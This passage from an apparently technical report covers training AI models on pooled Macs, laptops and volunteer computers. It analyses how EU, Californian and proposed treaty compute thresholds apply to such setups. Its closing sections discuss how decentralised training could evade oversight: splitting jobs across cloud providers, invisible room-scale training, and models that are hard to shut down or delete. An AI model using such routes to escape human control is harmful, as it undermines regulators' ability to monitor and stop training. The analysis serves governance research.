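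The small batch explains much of this. The two processes shared only eight examples per step, which one GPU could finish in 0.13 seconds, while sending the 384 MB gradient takes 0.31 seconds at about 10 Gbit/s, the README's figure for an ordinary connection over Thunderbolt. Adding the time to compute each process's four examples gives about 21 examples per second, close to the reported 23. The developer had tested MCCL on two MacBooks joined by Thunderbolt 3, but the README's benchmark command runs both processes on one Mac, so this result may not have involved a cable.

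Sasso and colleagues report a much better result in their October 2026 paper. They trained an image model with 113.5 million parameters on 24 M4 Max Mac Studios, connected through a switch by 10-gigabit Ethernet. One Mac processed 198 images per second, and 24 processed 4,568, which is 95.9 percent of a perfect 24-fold speed-up.

This is close to a wired version of the running example. The gradient was 454 MB, and a step took 1.29 seconds on one Mac. MCCL sends the gradient in 18 pieces while the GPU is still computing, so only the last piece adds much delay. Using 24 Macs instead of one added 55 milliseconds per step. If the same 24 Macs shared a 200 Mbit/s radio channel, each exchange would take about 14 minutes.

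The high efficiency depends on each Mac having enough work. Each Mac processed 256 images per step, which gave it over a second of computation to overlap with the exchange. With a smaller model and 64 images per Mac, a step took 305 milliseconds on 24 Macs, compared with 227 on one.

Processing 24 times as many images does not make a model learn 24 times as fast. After 400 steps, the smaller model reached 63.2 percent accuracy with 24 Macs and 42.0 percent with one, but the 24 Macs had processed 24 times as much data. Sasso and colleagues did not measure how long one Mac would need to reach 63.2 percent.

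Skywalker owns more than 200 of these Macs and estimates that at least 100 are idle for 12 hours a night. At 5.5 Macs per A100 data-centre chip, those 100 could replace 18 A100s, or about $200,000 of cloud computing a year. The $200,000 figure excludes electricity and the time lost when a sound editor needs a machine back.

Using more machines also exposed faults that had not appeared with two. At 24 Macs, gradients were occasionally corrupted. The corruption stopped whenever the engineers added a command to print what was happening, because the command made the GPU finish its work before continuing. This prevented one exchange from overwriting data that another was still using.

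Another fault occurred even on a single Mac. For audio clips longer than about 65,000 samples, Apple's software calculated wrong gradients for one common operation. It gave no warning, and in one test the error rose from 1.8 to 5.5 when it should have fallen to 0.9. The engineers now check each new model's gradients against a slower, more precise calculation before training it on the cluster.

Even with cables, training stops if one Mac drops out. MCCL cancels the exchanges in progress, and the job has to restart from its last saved copy. Sasso and colleagues plan to let jobs restart automatically with the remaining machines, which would be useful in a studio where editors sometimes log in to their Macs from home at night.

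## Consumer computers pooled over the internet: a 14-Mac run and CrowdGPT

Computers far apart can share a training job more easily if most of the work can be split into independent pieces. In July 2026 Pluralis Research described a reinforcement learning run that used fourteen Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto. The Macs used a language model with 8.3 billion parameters to attempt questions. A single Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, updated the model from their attempts, so the Macs never exchanged gradients.

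### Fourteen Macs and one B200

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the trainer makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. Pluralis used biomedical questions, which the model could answer from memory or by searching 16 million research paper abstracts. An attempt succeeded if the reference answer appeared in the model's final answer.

The Macs generated eight attempts at each question, and the trainer compared each attempt's score with the average for all eight. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the differences are zero and that question provides no training signal.

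Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating the attempts often takes more than 90 percent of the time. Generation requires memory for the model and the unfinished attempts, but not for gradients or optimiser averages. The model suits the Macs' large memory and modest speed because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Like Covenant-72B's participants, the Macs and the B200 exchange files through Cloudflare's online storage instead of connecting to each other directly. The B200 uploads a new version of the model roughly every ten minutes. Each Mac downloads it when ready and uploads each group of eight attempts as soon as the group finishes. This arrangement needs no incoming connections, which home routers usually block.

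In tests, a Mac with Apple's M4 Pro chip worked on 64 attempts at a time and completed about 485 an hour. Miahi's own MacBook, with 18 GB of memory, handled only 8 at a time because Miahi was also using it for other things, and it crashed when running 16. A Mac that delivers fewer attempts does not delay the others.

### Sending half a percent of the parameters

The Macs store each parameter at 8 bits, so a copy of the model takes 9 GB instead of the 16.9 GB it would take at 16 bits. At 100 Mbit/s, roughly the median home speed, downloading 9 GB takes 12 minutes, and by then the B200 has stored another version. Pluralis avoided most of this traffic with PULSE, a method that sends only the parameters whose rounded values have changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why so few of these values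 change.

The trainer keeps each parameter at 32 bits, and at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update moves it by about 0.000003. But the model calculates with copies rounded to BF16, a common 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A parameter near 0.02 that starts in the middle of its rounding range would need about 20 updates in the same direction before its rounded value changed, and one near 0.6 would need about 650.

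Miahi and Belilovsky tested five models from three families. About 99 percent of the rounded parameters stayed the same from one update to the next, even though almost every parameter had a non-zero gradient. The saving depends on the small learning rate, because higher rates change more of the rounded values. PULSE would therefore probably help less in training from scratch.

PULSE loses no information that the Macs could use. The trainer sends the new rounded values, so each Mac gets exactly the copy that a full download would have given it. Changes too small to affect the rounded values build up in the trainer's 32-bit parameters until they do. SparseLoCo's error feedback also saves changes for later, but its devices miss some of them in the meantime.

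In the Mac run, a typical new version changed 0.55 percent of the parameters and took 82 MB to send, about 110 times less than the full 9 GB. That is about 1.8 bytes per changed parameter, with one byte for the new value and the rest for its position. An earlier deployment by Miahi and Belilovsky saved slightly more. Its model had seven billion 16-bit parameters, and updates averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB.

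A Mac that joins late needs a full copy of the model before it can apply any changes, so the B200 stores one every 20 versions. A Mac joining at version 27 downloads version 20 and then seven sets of changes. One newcomer was ready in 124 seconds, which must have needed a connection of at least 580 Mbit/s.

### Learning from an older model's attempts

By the time the B200 uses an attempt, it has usually updated the model about eight times, or two versions, since the Mac downloaded its copy. The B200 discards attempts more than three versions old and uses each group at most three times.

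Much of the delay comes from the B200's own queue, but the Macs can add to the delay. A Mac running 128 attempts at once produces more tokens per second than one running 64, but a batch takes 16 minutes instead of eight. The Mac completes no more attempts per hour because it spends more of its time processing questions and search results.

The 8-bit copies cause another mismatch. Even with the same version of the model, a Mac and the B200 give the same token slightly different probabilities. Trainers commonly divide one probability by the other and limit the update if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2. Miahi found that 6.5 percent of tokens fell outside this range, compared with 3.1 percent when a B200 also generated the attempts.

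Ratios make small differences in the probabilities of rare tokens look large. If the Mac gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the B200 gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 15, although the difference is only 0.0014. The two probabilities differed by more than 0.2 for only 0.08 percent of tokens. Pluralis therefore ignored a token only if the difference was more than 0.2 and the update would widen it. Suppose the Mac gave a token 0.3 and the B200 now gives it 0.6. The token is ignored if the attempt succeeded, because raising its probability would widen the gap, but it counts if the attempt failed, because lowering its probability would narrow the gap. Once the run had settled down, about 0.3 percent of the tokens were lost because of the mismatch.

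### From 29 to 63 percent

After 444 updates, or about 18 hours, the model answered 63 percent of unseen questions correctly on a single attempt, up from 29 percent. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 60 to 83 percent.

Much of the gain probably came from learning when to search. The model ran a search on 22 percent of the unseen questions early in the run and on 83 percent at the end. In an earlier run it had stopped searching, because a correct answer from memory earned the same reward with less effort. Pluralis then chose training questions so that three quarters required a search.

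The scoring is lenient, since an answer that lists several possibilities can count as correct, but Pluralis used the same rule throughout. More importantly, Miahi gives no result for the same training with data-centre chips generating the attempts, so it is hard to say how much the 8-bit copies and old attempts reduced accuracy. The evidence on speed is better, since the B200 waited less than two seconds for data on most updates.

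Thirteen or fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 busy, with reused attempts making up about half of each batch. Miahi suggests that thousands of Macs could join such a run. At the same ratio, a thousand Macs would need about 70 B200s in the data centre.

### CrowdGPT

Training is harder in CrowdGPT because volunteers' PCs have to train a new model from random parameters. Each volunteer runs a program that downloads the starting parameters and contributes computing power to the shared training. The project's model page, *Crowd-v1*, describes a language model with 24 layers and 657,787,392 parameters, stored on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

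The page also lists a size of about 502 million parameters and a 16-bit file of about 1.0 GB. A model with 658 million parameters would need 1.3 GB. The smaller figures fit the same design with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so they may be left over from an earlier version. Crowd-v1 has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, compatible with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the table for those tokens holds more than a third of the model's parameters.

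Crowd-v1 shares Qwen's vocabulary but doesn't inherit its abilities. It cannot produce coherent text until volunteers have trained it, and the page lists no test scores to compare with those of small Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model that Miahi and Belilovsky used has only about 500 million parameters but could already follow instructions when their experiments began.

At 20 tokens of text per parameter, training Crowd-v1 would take about 13 billion tokens and 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/9,000 of the compute needed for Covenant-72B. The example laptop would take 120 days to do this arithmetic, and a hundred such laptops could do it in a little over a day, so a fairly small crowd has enough computing power.

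A central server could be a tighter limit. Sending 1.3 GB to each of a thousand volunteers, or 1.3 TB in total, would take almost three hours at 1 Gbit/s. A sudden rush of volunteers could overload such a server before they had contributed anything. If they also returned full updates through the same server, it would receive at least as much data again in every round. Hugging Face can handle the first download, but the volunteers also need later versions of the model. CrowdGPT does not explain on the page how the PCs combine their updates, so it is unclear how much of this traffic a server would carry.

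### Running the same projects in one room

Both projects depend on services that a room without internet access would have to replace.

| Job | Pluralis run | CrowdGPT | In one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | one B200 | volunteers' PCs | a desktop with a lot of memory, or the PCs themselves |
| Storing the parameters | Cloudflare | Hugging Face, at least for the starting version | a folder on one computer |
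| Supplying data | questions and a search tool | training text | copies made in advance |
| Distributing the software | GitHub | GitHub | installed in advance |

The B200 is the hardest part of the Pluralis run to replace. At 12 bytes per parameter, training the whole model takes about 100 GB of memory, not counting activations. Few laptops have that much, but a Mac Studio with 512 GB does.

The Mac Studio would be much slower than the B200, which took about 140 seconds per update. Each update used 256 attempts, and attempts averaged about 1,000 tokens in one of Miahi's tests. Huang and colleagues measured 264 tokens per second on one Mac Studio. At that speed, the 256,000 tokens for one update would take 16 minutes, and 444 updates would take five days.

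This is a rough estimate. A mixture of experts should need less arithmetic per token, but the trainer also has to process the questions and search results. If the estimate is about right, two Macs generating attempts would keep the Mac Studio busy, and most of the other twelve would not be needed.

Several trainers could share the updates with PULSELoCo, a version of DiLoCo that sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 value and keeps the rest for later. With four trainers and a seven-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky cut each trainer's update from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB and matched DiLoCo's accuracy on mathematics problems. If the four shared a 200 Mbit/s radio channel and each sent its update to the other three, an exchange would take 14 minutes, compared with two hours for full updates in a ring. Every trainer would still need enough memory for the whole model. The trainers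 exchanged updates at least once every eight steps, because attempts generated by the shared model become less useful as each trainer's copy moves away from it.

Cloudflare's storage is easy to replace, since computers on the same local network can usually connect to each other directly. One of them could keep the latest full copy and the changes since then. Sending 82 MB of changes to each of fourteen Macs over the shared channel would take 46 seconds, compared with 84 minutes for the full 9 GB copy, so PULSE matters even more here than over the internet. At four bytes per token and four for its probability, 256 attempts add only about 2 MB.

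The Macs would also need the questions and the search tool. If each abstract takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, 16 million would take up 24 GB, plus space for a search index. One computer could store the collection and handle searches from all the Macs over the local network.

CrowdGPT would need less new hardware, because ordinary PCs already do the training. The PCs could combine their updates through DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, without a central server. Training Crowd-v1 with either method would take about 13 GB of memory before activations, which is too much for a laptop with 10 GB to spare. Eight laptops with enough memory would need about 15 days of computing. A full exchange among them would take 25 minutes over the shared channel, or about 40 seconds with the compression used for Covenant-72B.

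The laptops would not have to download the starting parameters, because CrowdGPT generates them from a fixed random seed. A computer with the right software can produce the same numbers and check them against the published checksum. The laptops would still need a copy of the training text. Crowd-v1's vocabulary is too large for two-byte numbers, so each token takes four bytes and 13 billion tokens take up about 53 GB. If each laptop receives only its own eighth, distributing all the text takes 35 minutes by radio. An external drive would work just as well.

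## How compute thresholds apply to a room of laptops

Several laws and proposals impose duties or bans based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Thirty laptops that each sustain 5 trillion FLOP per second, the speed assumed in the running example, would need about 2,100 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU's strictest rules for AI models begin. If they have enough memory, the same laptops could take about an hour to adapt a model that someone else has already trained, and the rules apply to almost none of this work.

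### What the rules count

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the existing rules.

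The Act gives no compute figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even if training it took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could be covered below 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

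Splitting training among many devices does not lower the amount of computation that counts toward a threshold. If developers average the parameters of several copies of a model, as in DiLoCo, they have to include the computation behind every copy. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they also have to include the computation used to generate private training data, even data they later discard, so the computation behind attempts like those of Pluralis's fourteen Macs would count. They can leave out failed experiments and any recomputation of activations done to save memory. When a group develops a model together, the Commission usually treats its coordinator as the provider.

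These duties begin when someone supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Friends who train a model for themselves would normally have no such duties. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company can't assume the same about a model it keeps in-house. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally for work that is essential to a service for customers or that affects people's rights.

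Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It seems to be focusing on large companies. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

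California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

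*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits, in a draft treaty that no government has adopted. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes much higher limits, with registration above 10²⁵ FLOP and a cap at 10²⁷.

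### How long thirty laptops would take

The Commission accepts either of two estimates of training compute. One is the formula 6ND. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of devices (not the number of parameters, as in 6ND), L is the training time in seconds, H is each device's peak speed, and U is the share of that peak it achieves. For the example laptop, H × U is 5 trillion FLOP per second. In a year, thirty of them perform

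30 × 31.6 million × 5 × 10¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

if they never stop to communicate.

The 5 trillion figure is an assumption. Measured training speeds range from about 1.3 trillion for Xue and colleagues' M2 Pro laptop to about 14 trillion for Huang and colleagues' Mac Studio, a desktop. The M4 Max, which Apple also sells in laptops, reached 15.1 trillion in Sasso and colleagues' tests, but only on large matrix multiplications. So 5 trillion is plausible for an expensive recent laptop and probably too high for an average one.

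The table shows how much this matters. For comparison, the last column covers 16 H100s and follows Scher and colleagues in assuming that they run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | 30 laptops at 1.3 trillion FLOP/s each | At 5 trillion | At 14 trillion | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: monitoring | 8 years | 2 years | 9 months | 7 days |
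| 10²³ | EU: general-purpose model | 81 years | 21 years | 8 years | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban | 810 years | 210 years | 75 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk | 8,100 years | 2,100 years | 750 years | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ | California: frontier model | 81,000 years | 21,000 years | 7,500 years | 200 years |

The proposed monitoring threshold is the only one that a determined group might reach. At 5 trillion FLOP per second each, 63 laptops would reach it in a year, whereas reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would take about 63,000. Thirty Mac Studios would need centuries to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

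Communication lengthens all the times in the table. With thirty laptops on one 200 Mbit/s radio channel, a full exchange for the 124-million-parameter example takes 19 minutes. If the laptops train for 500 seconds between exchanges, they spend 70 percent of their time communicating, and the times in the table more than triple.

Memory is another obstacle to training large models. At 20 tokens of text per parameter, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model with about 290 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, training it takes 3.5 TB of memory, or 115 GB on each of the thirty laptops, not counting activations.

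A group could avoid this by training a small model on far more text. One of the European Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it would need about 12 GB of memory on each laptop, including what DiLoCo stores but not activations. Some laptops could hold that, but the training would take 27 years.

### When a room counts as a cluster

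Scher and colleagues would also regulate the hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work on the same job. The laptops are in one room and train one model, so a slow radio link would not exempt them. Ansari notes that a reporting rule in a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, covered only clusters networked at more than 100 Gbit/s.

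The laptops are well below the speed limit. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 15,824 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 1,000 M4 Max machines would match that at the speed Sasso and colleagues measured. The draft's second measure of speed gives more weight to 32-bit arithmetic, and by that measure about 600 would be enough. Either way, thirty of them count as less than one H100. The laptops' total speed might be somewhat higher, because the draft also counts NPUs, the small AI processors in many laptops and phones.

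The memory limit is much easier to exceed. A cluster also falls under the proposal if its chips have more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. Thirty laptops with 48 GB each have 1,440 GB. On a Mac, the main processor and the GPU share memory, and the definition does not make clear whether shared memory counts. If it does, three Mac Studios with 512 GB each would exceed the limit. Huang and colleagues' four Mac Studios would exceed it by 60 percent, although together they have less than a quarter of one H100's computing power.

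This is probably unintended, because Scher and colleagues chose their limits partly to leave hobbyists and consumers alone. They added the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training. The risk of such training also makes it difficult to exempt small clusters, as Scher and Thiergart had already pointed out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). A final treaty would need a clearer definition of memory, or a minimum speed below which memory does not matter.

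### What the room can train from scratch

A model with one billion parameters is a more realistic project. Training it on 20 billion tokens takes

6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or a little over nine days for the thirty laptops. That is about 1/800 of the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model and 1/80 of the proposed monitoring threshold.

The nine-day estimate excludes the time spent exchanging updates. Suppose the laptops use DiLoCo, with 500 ten-second steps between exchanges and 16-bit updates of 2 GB. They would train for 83 minutes and then spend 77 minutes exchanging updates by radio, so the run would take about 18 days. Connecting them to a gigabit switch would cut each exchange to about half a minute and bring the total back to nine days.

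Each laptop also needs about 20 GB of memory before activations, and Xue and colleagues found that many laptops can spare only half that. Thirty copies of the model would probably also learn less from the text than one would, because DiLoCo's penalty grows with the number of copies.

### Adapting an open model

Many companies publish the parameters of finished models, which anyone can then download and train further. Adapting a nine-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, or about 40 million characters of text, takes

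6 × 9 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

which thirty laptops can do in an hour. Changing all the parameters would take at least 108 GB of memory per copy, so most groups would train an adapter instead. At 4 bits per parameter, the frozen model takes up only 4.5 GB. An adapter with 10 million parameters has a 40 MB update, which thirty laptops can exchange by radio in about a minute and a half, so a few exchanges would add only minutes.

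An existing model that is trained further on laptops keeps most of the abilities that its original developer used far more computation to create. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to count only the new training toward a compute threshold or the original training as well.

The European Commission considers someone who modifies a general-purpose model to be its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The laptops would need about 350 years to reach a third of that.

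People often don't know how much computation went into a model and can't estimate it. In that case the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses a systemic risk. The room would need seven years to reach the lower limit, which is about 60,000 times the computation in the one-hour job. Someone who exceeds the limit has to document only the modification, unless the original model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

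California's SB 53 has a similar effect. It treats a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Someone who downloads a model above that threshold and adapts it on a laptop therefore seems to have no duties under the law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning: according to the California State Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. The room of laptops would have needed more than 6,000 years to perform that many operations.

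Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. They accept that nobody can stop people from using parameters that are already public, but think governments could prevent large modifications. Jobs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would need approval. The nine-billion-parameter model would reach the lower threshold after training on about 185 billion tokens, 18,500 times as much text as in the one-hour job.

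The rules differ more on distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would add it to the total. Under that rule, a small model trained on a room of laptops could exceed a threshold because of the model it learned from, even if the laptops ran for only a few days.

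### Compared with one good computer

A single computer can already do much of this. The table leaves out communication and memory limits. The figures are based on a Mac Studio that sustains 14 trillion FLOP per second and an H100 that runs at half its 16-bit peak, the rate the Commission assumes for it in one of its examples.

| Job | One laptop | Thirty laptops | One Mac Studio | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
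| Adapting a 9-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 30 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 18 minutes |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 9 months | 9 days | 3 months | 3 days |
| Reaching 10²³ FLOP | 630 years | 21 years | 230 years | 6 years |

Networking laptops together helps little with adapting a model, because a single laptop with enough memory could do it over a weekend and a Mac Studio could do it overnight. The Mac Studio also has enough memory to update all nine billion of the model's parameters, which thirty ordinary laptops could do only by splitting the model among them.

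Pooling laptops makes more difference to training from scratch, where a group could train a model in two or three weeks that would take one laptop nine months. But a single H100 would be about three times as fast as the whole room, even if the laptops lost no time communicating. The group's main advantage is that its members may already own the laptops.

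## How training without data centres affects oversight

Rules based on computing power work best when training an advanced model takes a large, expensive cluster, because a government can find the cluster and identify its owner. If people could train comparable models over radio links or home internet connections, governments would lose much of that control. A room of laptops is far too slow for this. Larger groups of computers connected over the internet are getting closer, and researchers disagree about how much they will matter.

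### Why governments look at computing power

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, the chips' speed is easy to measure, and only a few companies design and make the most advanced ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that checking hardware is more promising than checking models, because researchers cannot yet reliably verify what goes on inside a model.

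*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Thirty laptops at 100 watts each draw 3 kilowatts, about the same as an electric kettle. Anyone can buy the laptops, and nobody keeps a record of what they compute.

Cloud companies keep records of chip use because they bill customers for it. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their activity. The software also covers only the cloud company's own machines.

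Heim and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, such as a group of laptops, from the rules, partly to protect privacy.

### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs a job across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central organisation coordinates them. The same algorithms help with both, but with distributed training a regulator can still question or fine the company running the job, or order it to stop.

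Kryś and colleagues also chart training runs by the number of parties and the number of places. INTELLECT-1, with several contributors on different continents, is in one corner. The corner for several parties in a single place has only a question mark because they had no example. Friends who bring their laptops to one room to train a model would fit there, but Skywalker Sound's Macs would not, since one company owns them all.

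Few projects are as decentralised as they sound, and in 2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system. A validator scored the updates for Covenant-72B, and a single B200 GPU updated the model in Pluralis's reinforcement learning run. Even a group of laptops that uses gossip needs someone to choose the model and the training text. For now, a regulator investigating such a project would probably find someone with substantial control over it.

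### Three concerns and a room of laptops

Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could avoid a reporting rule by dividing a large job among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees its full size. Methods such as DiLoCo make this more practical. The companies would have to share information to detect that a job had been divided.

Training on laptops in one room is even less visible, because it involves no cloud company and the updates never leave the room. This hardly matters while the laptops are too slow to come near the thresholds for the most capable models.

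A more realistic concern is that decentralised training could give more people access to advanced models, especially if the companies that now publish their models' parameters stop doing so. Kryś and colleagues expect it to be particularly useful for improving existing models, which usually requires less communication than training new ones.

Laptops can do that too, but Kryś and colleagues suggest judging such methods by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people could do without them. By that standard, a group of laptops adds very little, because one good computer can do the same job. If companies stopped publishing their models, thirty laptops could train only much smaller replacements.

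The remaining concern is whether anyone could shut a model down. When the computers are all in one room, stopping training is easy because someone can tell everybody to close their laptops. Long (2024) explains in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this is much harder over the internet, where a model spread over many computers keeps running as long as enough of them stay online to hold all its parts. If the participants earn money from the model, they have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to join.

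A finished model is difficult to withdraw even from a small group. With data parallelism, every laptop already has a complete copy. A model with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and copying it to another device takes 80 seconds at 200 Mbit/s. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Governments still have some influence over a large model after its release because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, running it for many users takes specialised chips, typically in data centres. A model small enough to train on laptops can also run on a laptop, so governments can't control it this way, but it is also much less capable.

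### How large decentralised runs could become

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

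Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2030. It considers the communication problem largely solvable, since developers have not yet combined all the methods for reducing traffic. Gathering enough computers is harder. The world's computing power equalled about 15.7 million H100 chips, and each of the largest data centres held less than 2 percent of it, but most owners of the rest will never lend it to a shared project.

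Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, gives one idea of how much computing volunteers might contribute. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's, would take about a hundred days. But Kryś and colleagues calculate that about 280,000 graphics cards did 94 percent of the work, and 4.8 million ordinary processors did the rest.

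Bitcoin suggests how much computing power people might contribute for money. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Long, who compares electricity use instead of cost, is more optimistic. Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. Cost seems the better guide because Bitcoin machines cannot train neural networks. Participants would have to buy new hardware, and AI hardware costs much more per watt.

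From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It expects this to allow another three to six years of rapid growth. That seems too long, since at a growth rate of 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

Runs since then have grown more slowly. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run that split a larger model among data-centre chips in different parts of the world and trained it at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The run covered only an early part of training. Completing it with 20 tokens of text per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

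In July 2026, *Agora* reported that 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics cards, had trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. The organisers also ran a few machines of their own. The error during training stayed close to that of a centralised run. Training this model takes about 100 GB of memory, not counting activations, which is more than a consumer card has, so each contributor held only part of the model.

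The table compares these examples with thirty laptops that sustain 5 trillion FLOP per second each and lose no time communicating.

| Run | Computers | Compute (FLOP) | Time for thirty laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* | mostly consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10²² | 5 years |
| INTELLECT-1 | data-centre chips in several countries | 6 × 10²² | 13 years |
| Covenant-72B | data-centre chips of up to 20 participants at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 100 years |
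| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | volunteers' computers | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,400 years |
| Data centre for the price of Bitcoin's equipment | new AI chips | 3 × 10²⁷ | 630,000 years |

Training Pluralis-8B took the equivalent of about 1,500 such laptops working for the whole 40 days. A university could own that many, but they could not all share one radio channel.

### Whether compute rules can last

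Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that governments can still keep track of frontier training. Compute governance researchers Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for such training, even across all their sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Linking many small data centres would also require large amounts of fibre-optic cable, and the construction would be easy to notice.

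In the same article, the researcher Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says that a network of ordinary computers could almost never train a frontier model, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI later judged speed to be less of a problem, but the small number of owners remains a good argument. Transformer makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips. Pluralis's run with fourteen Macs and one B200 is an example.

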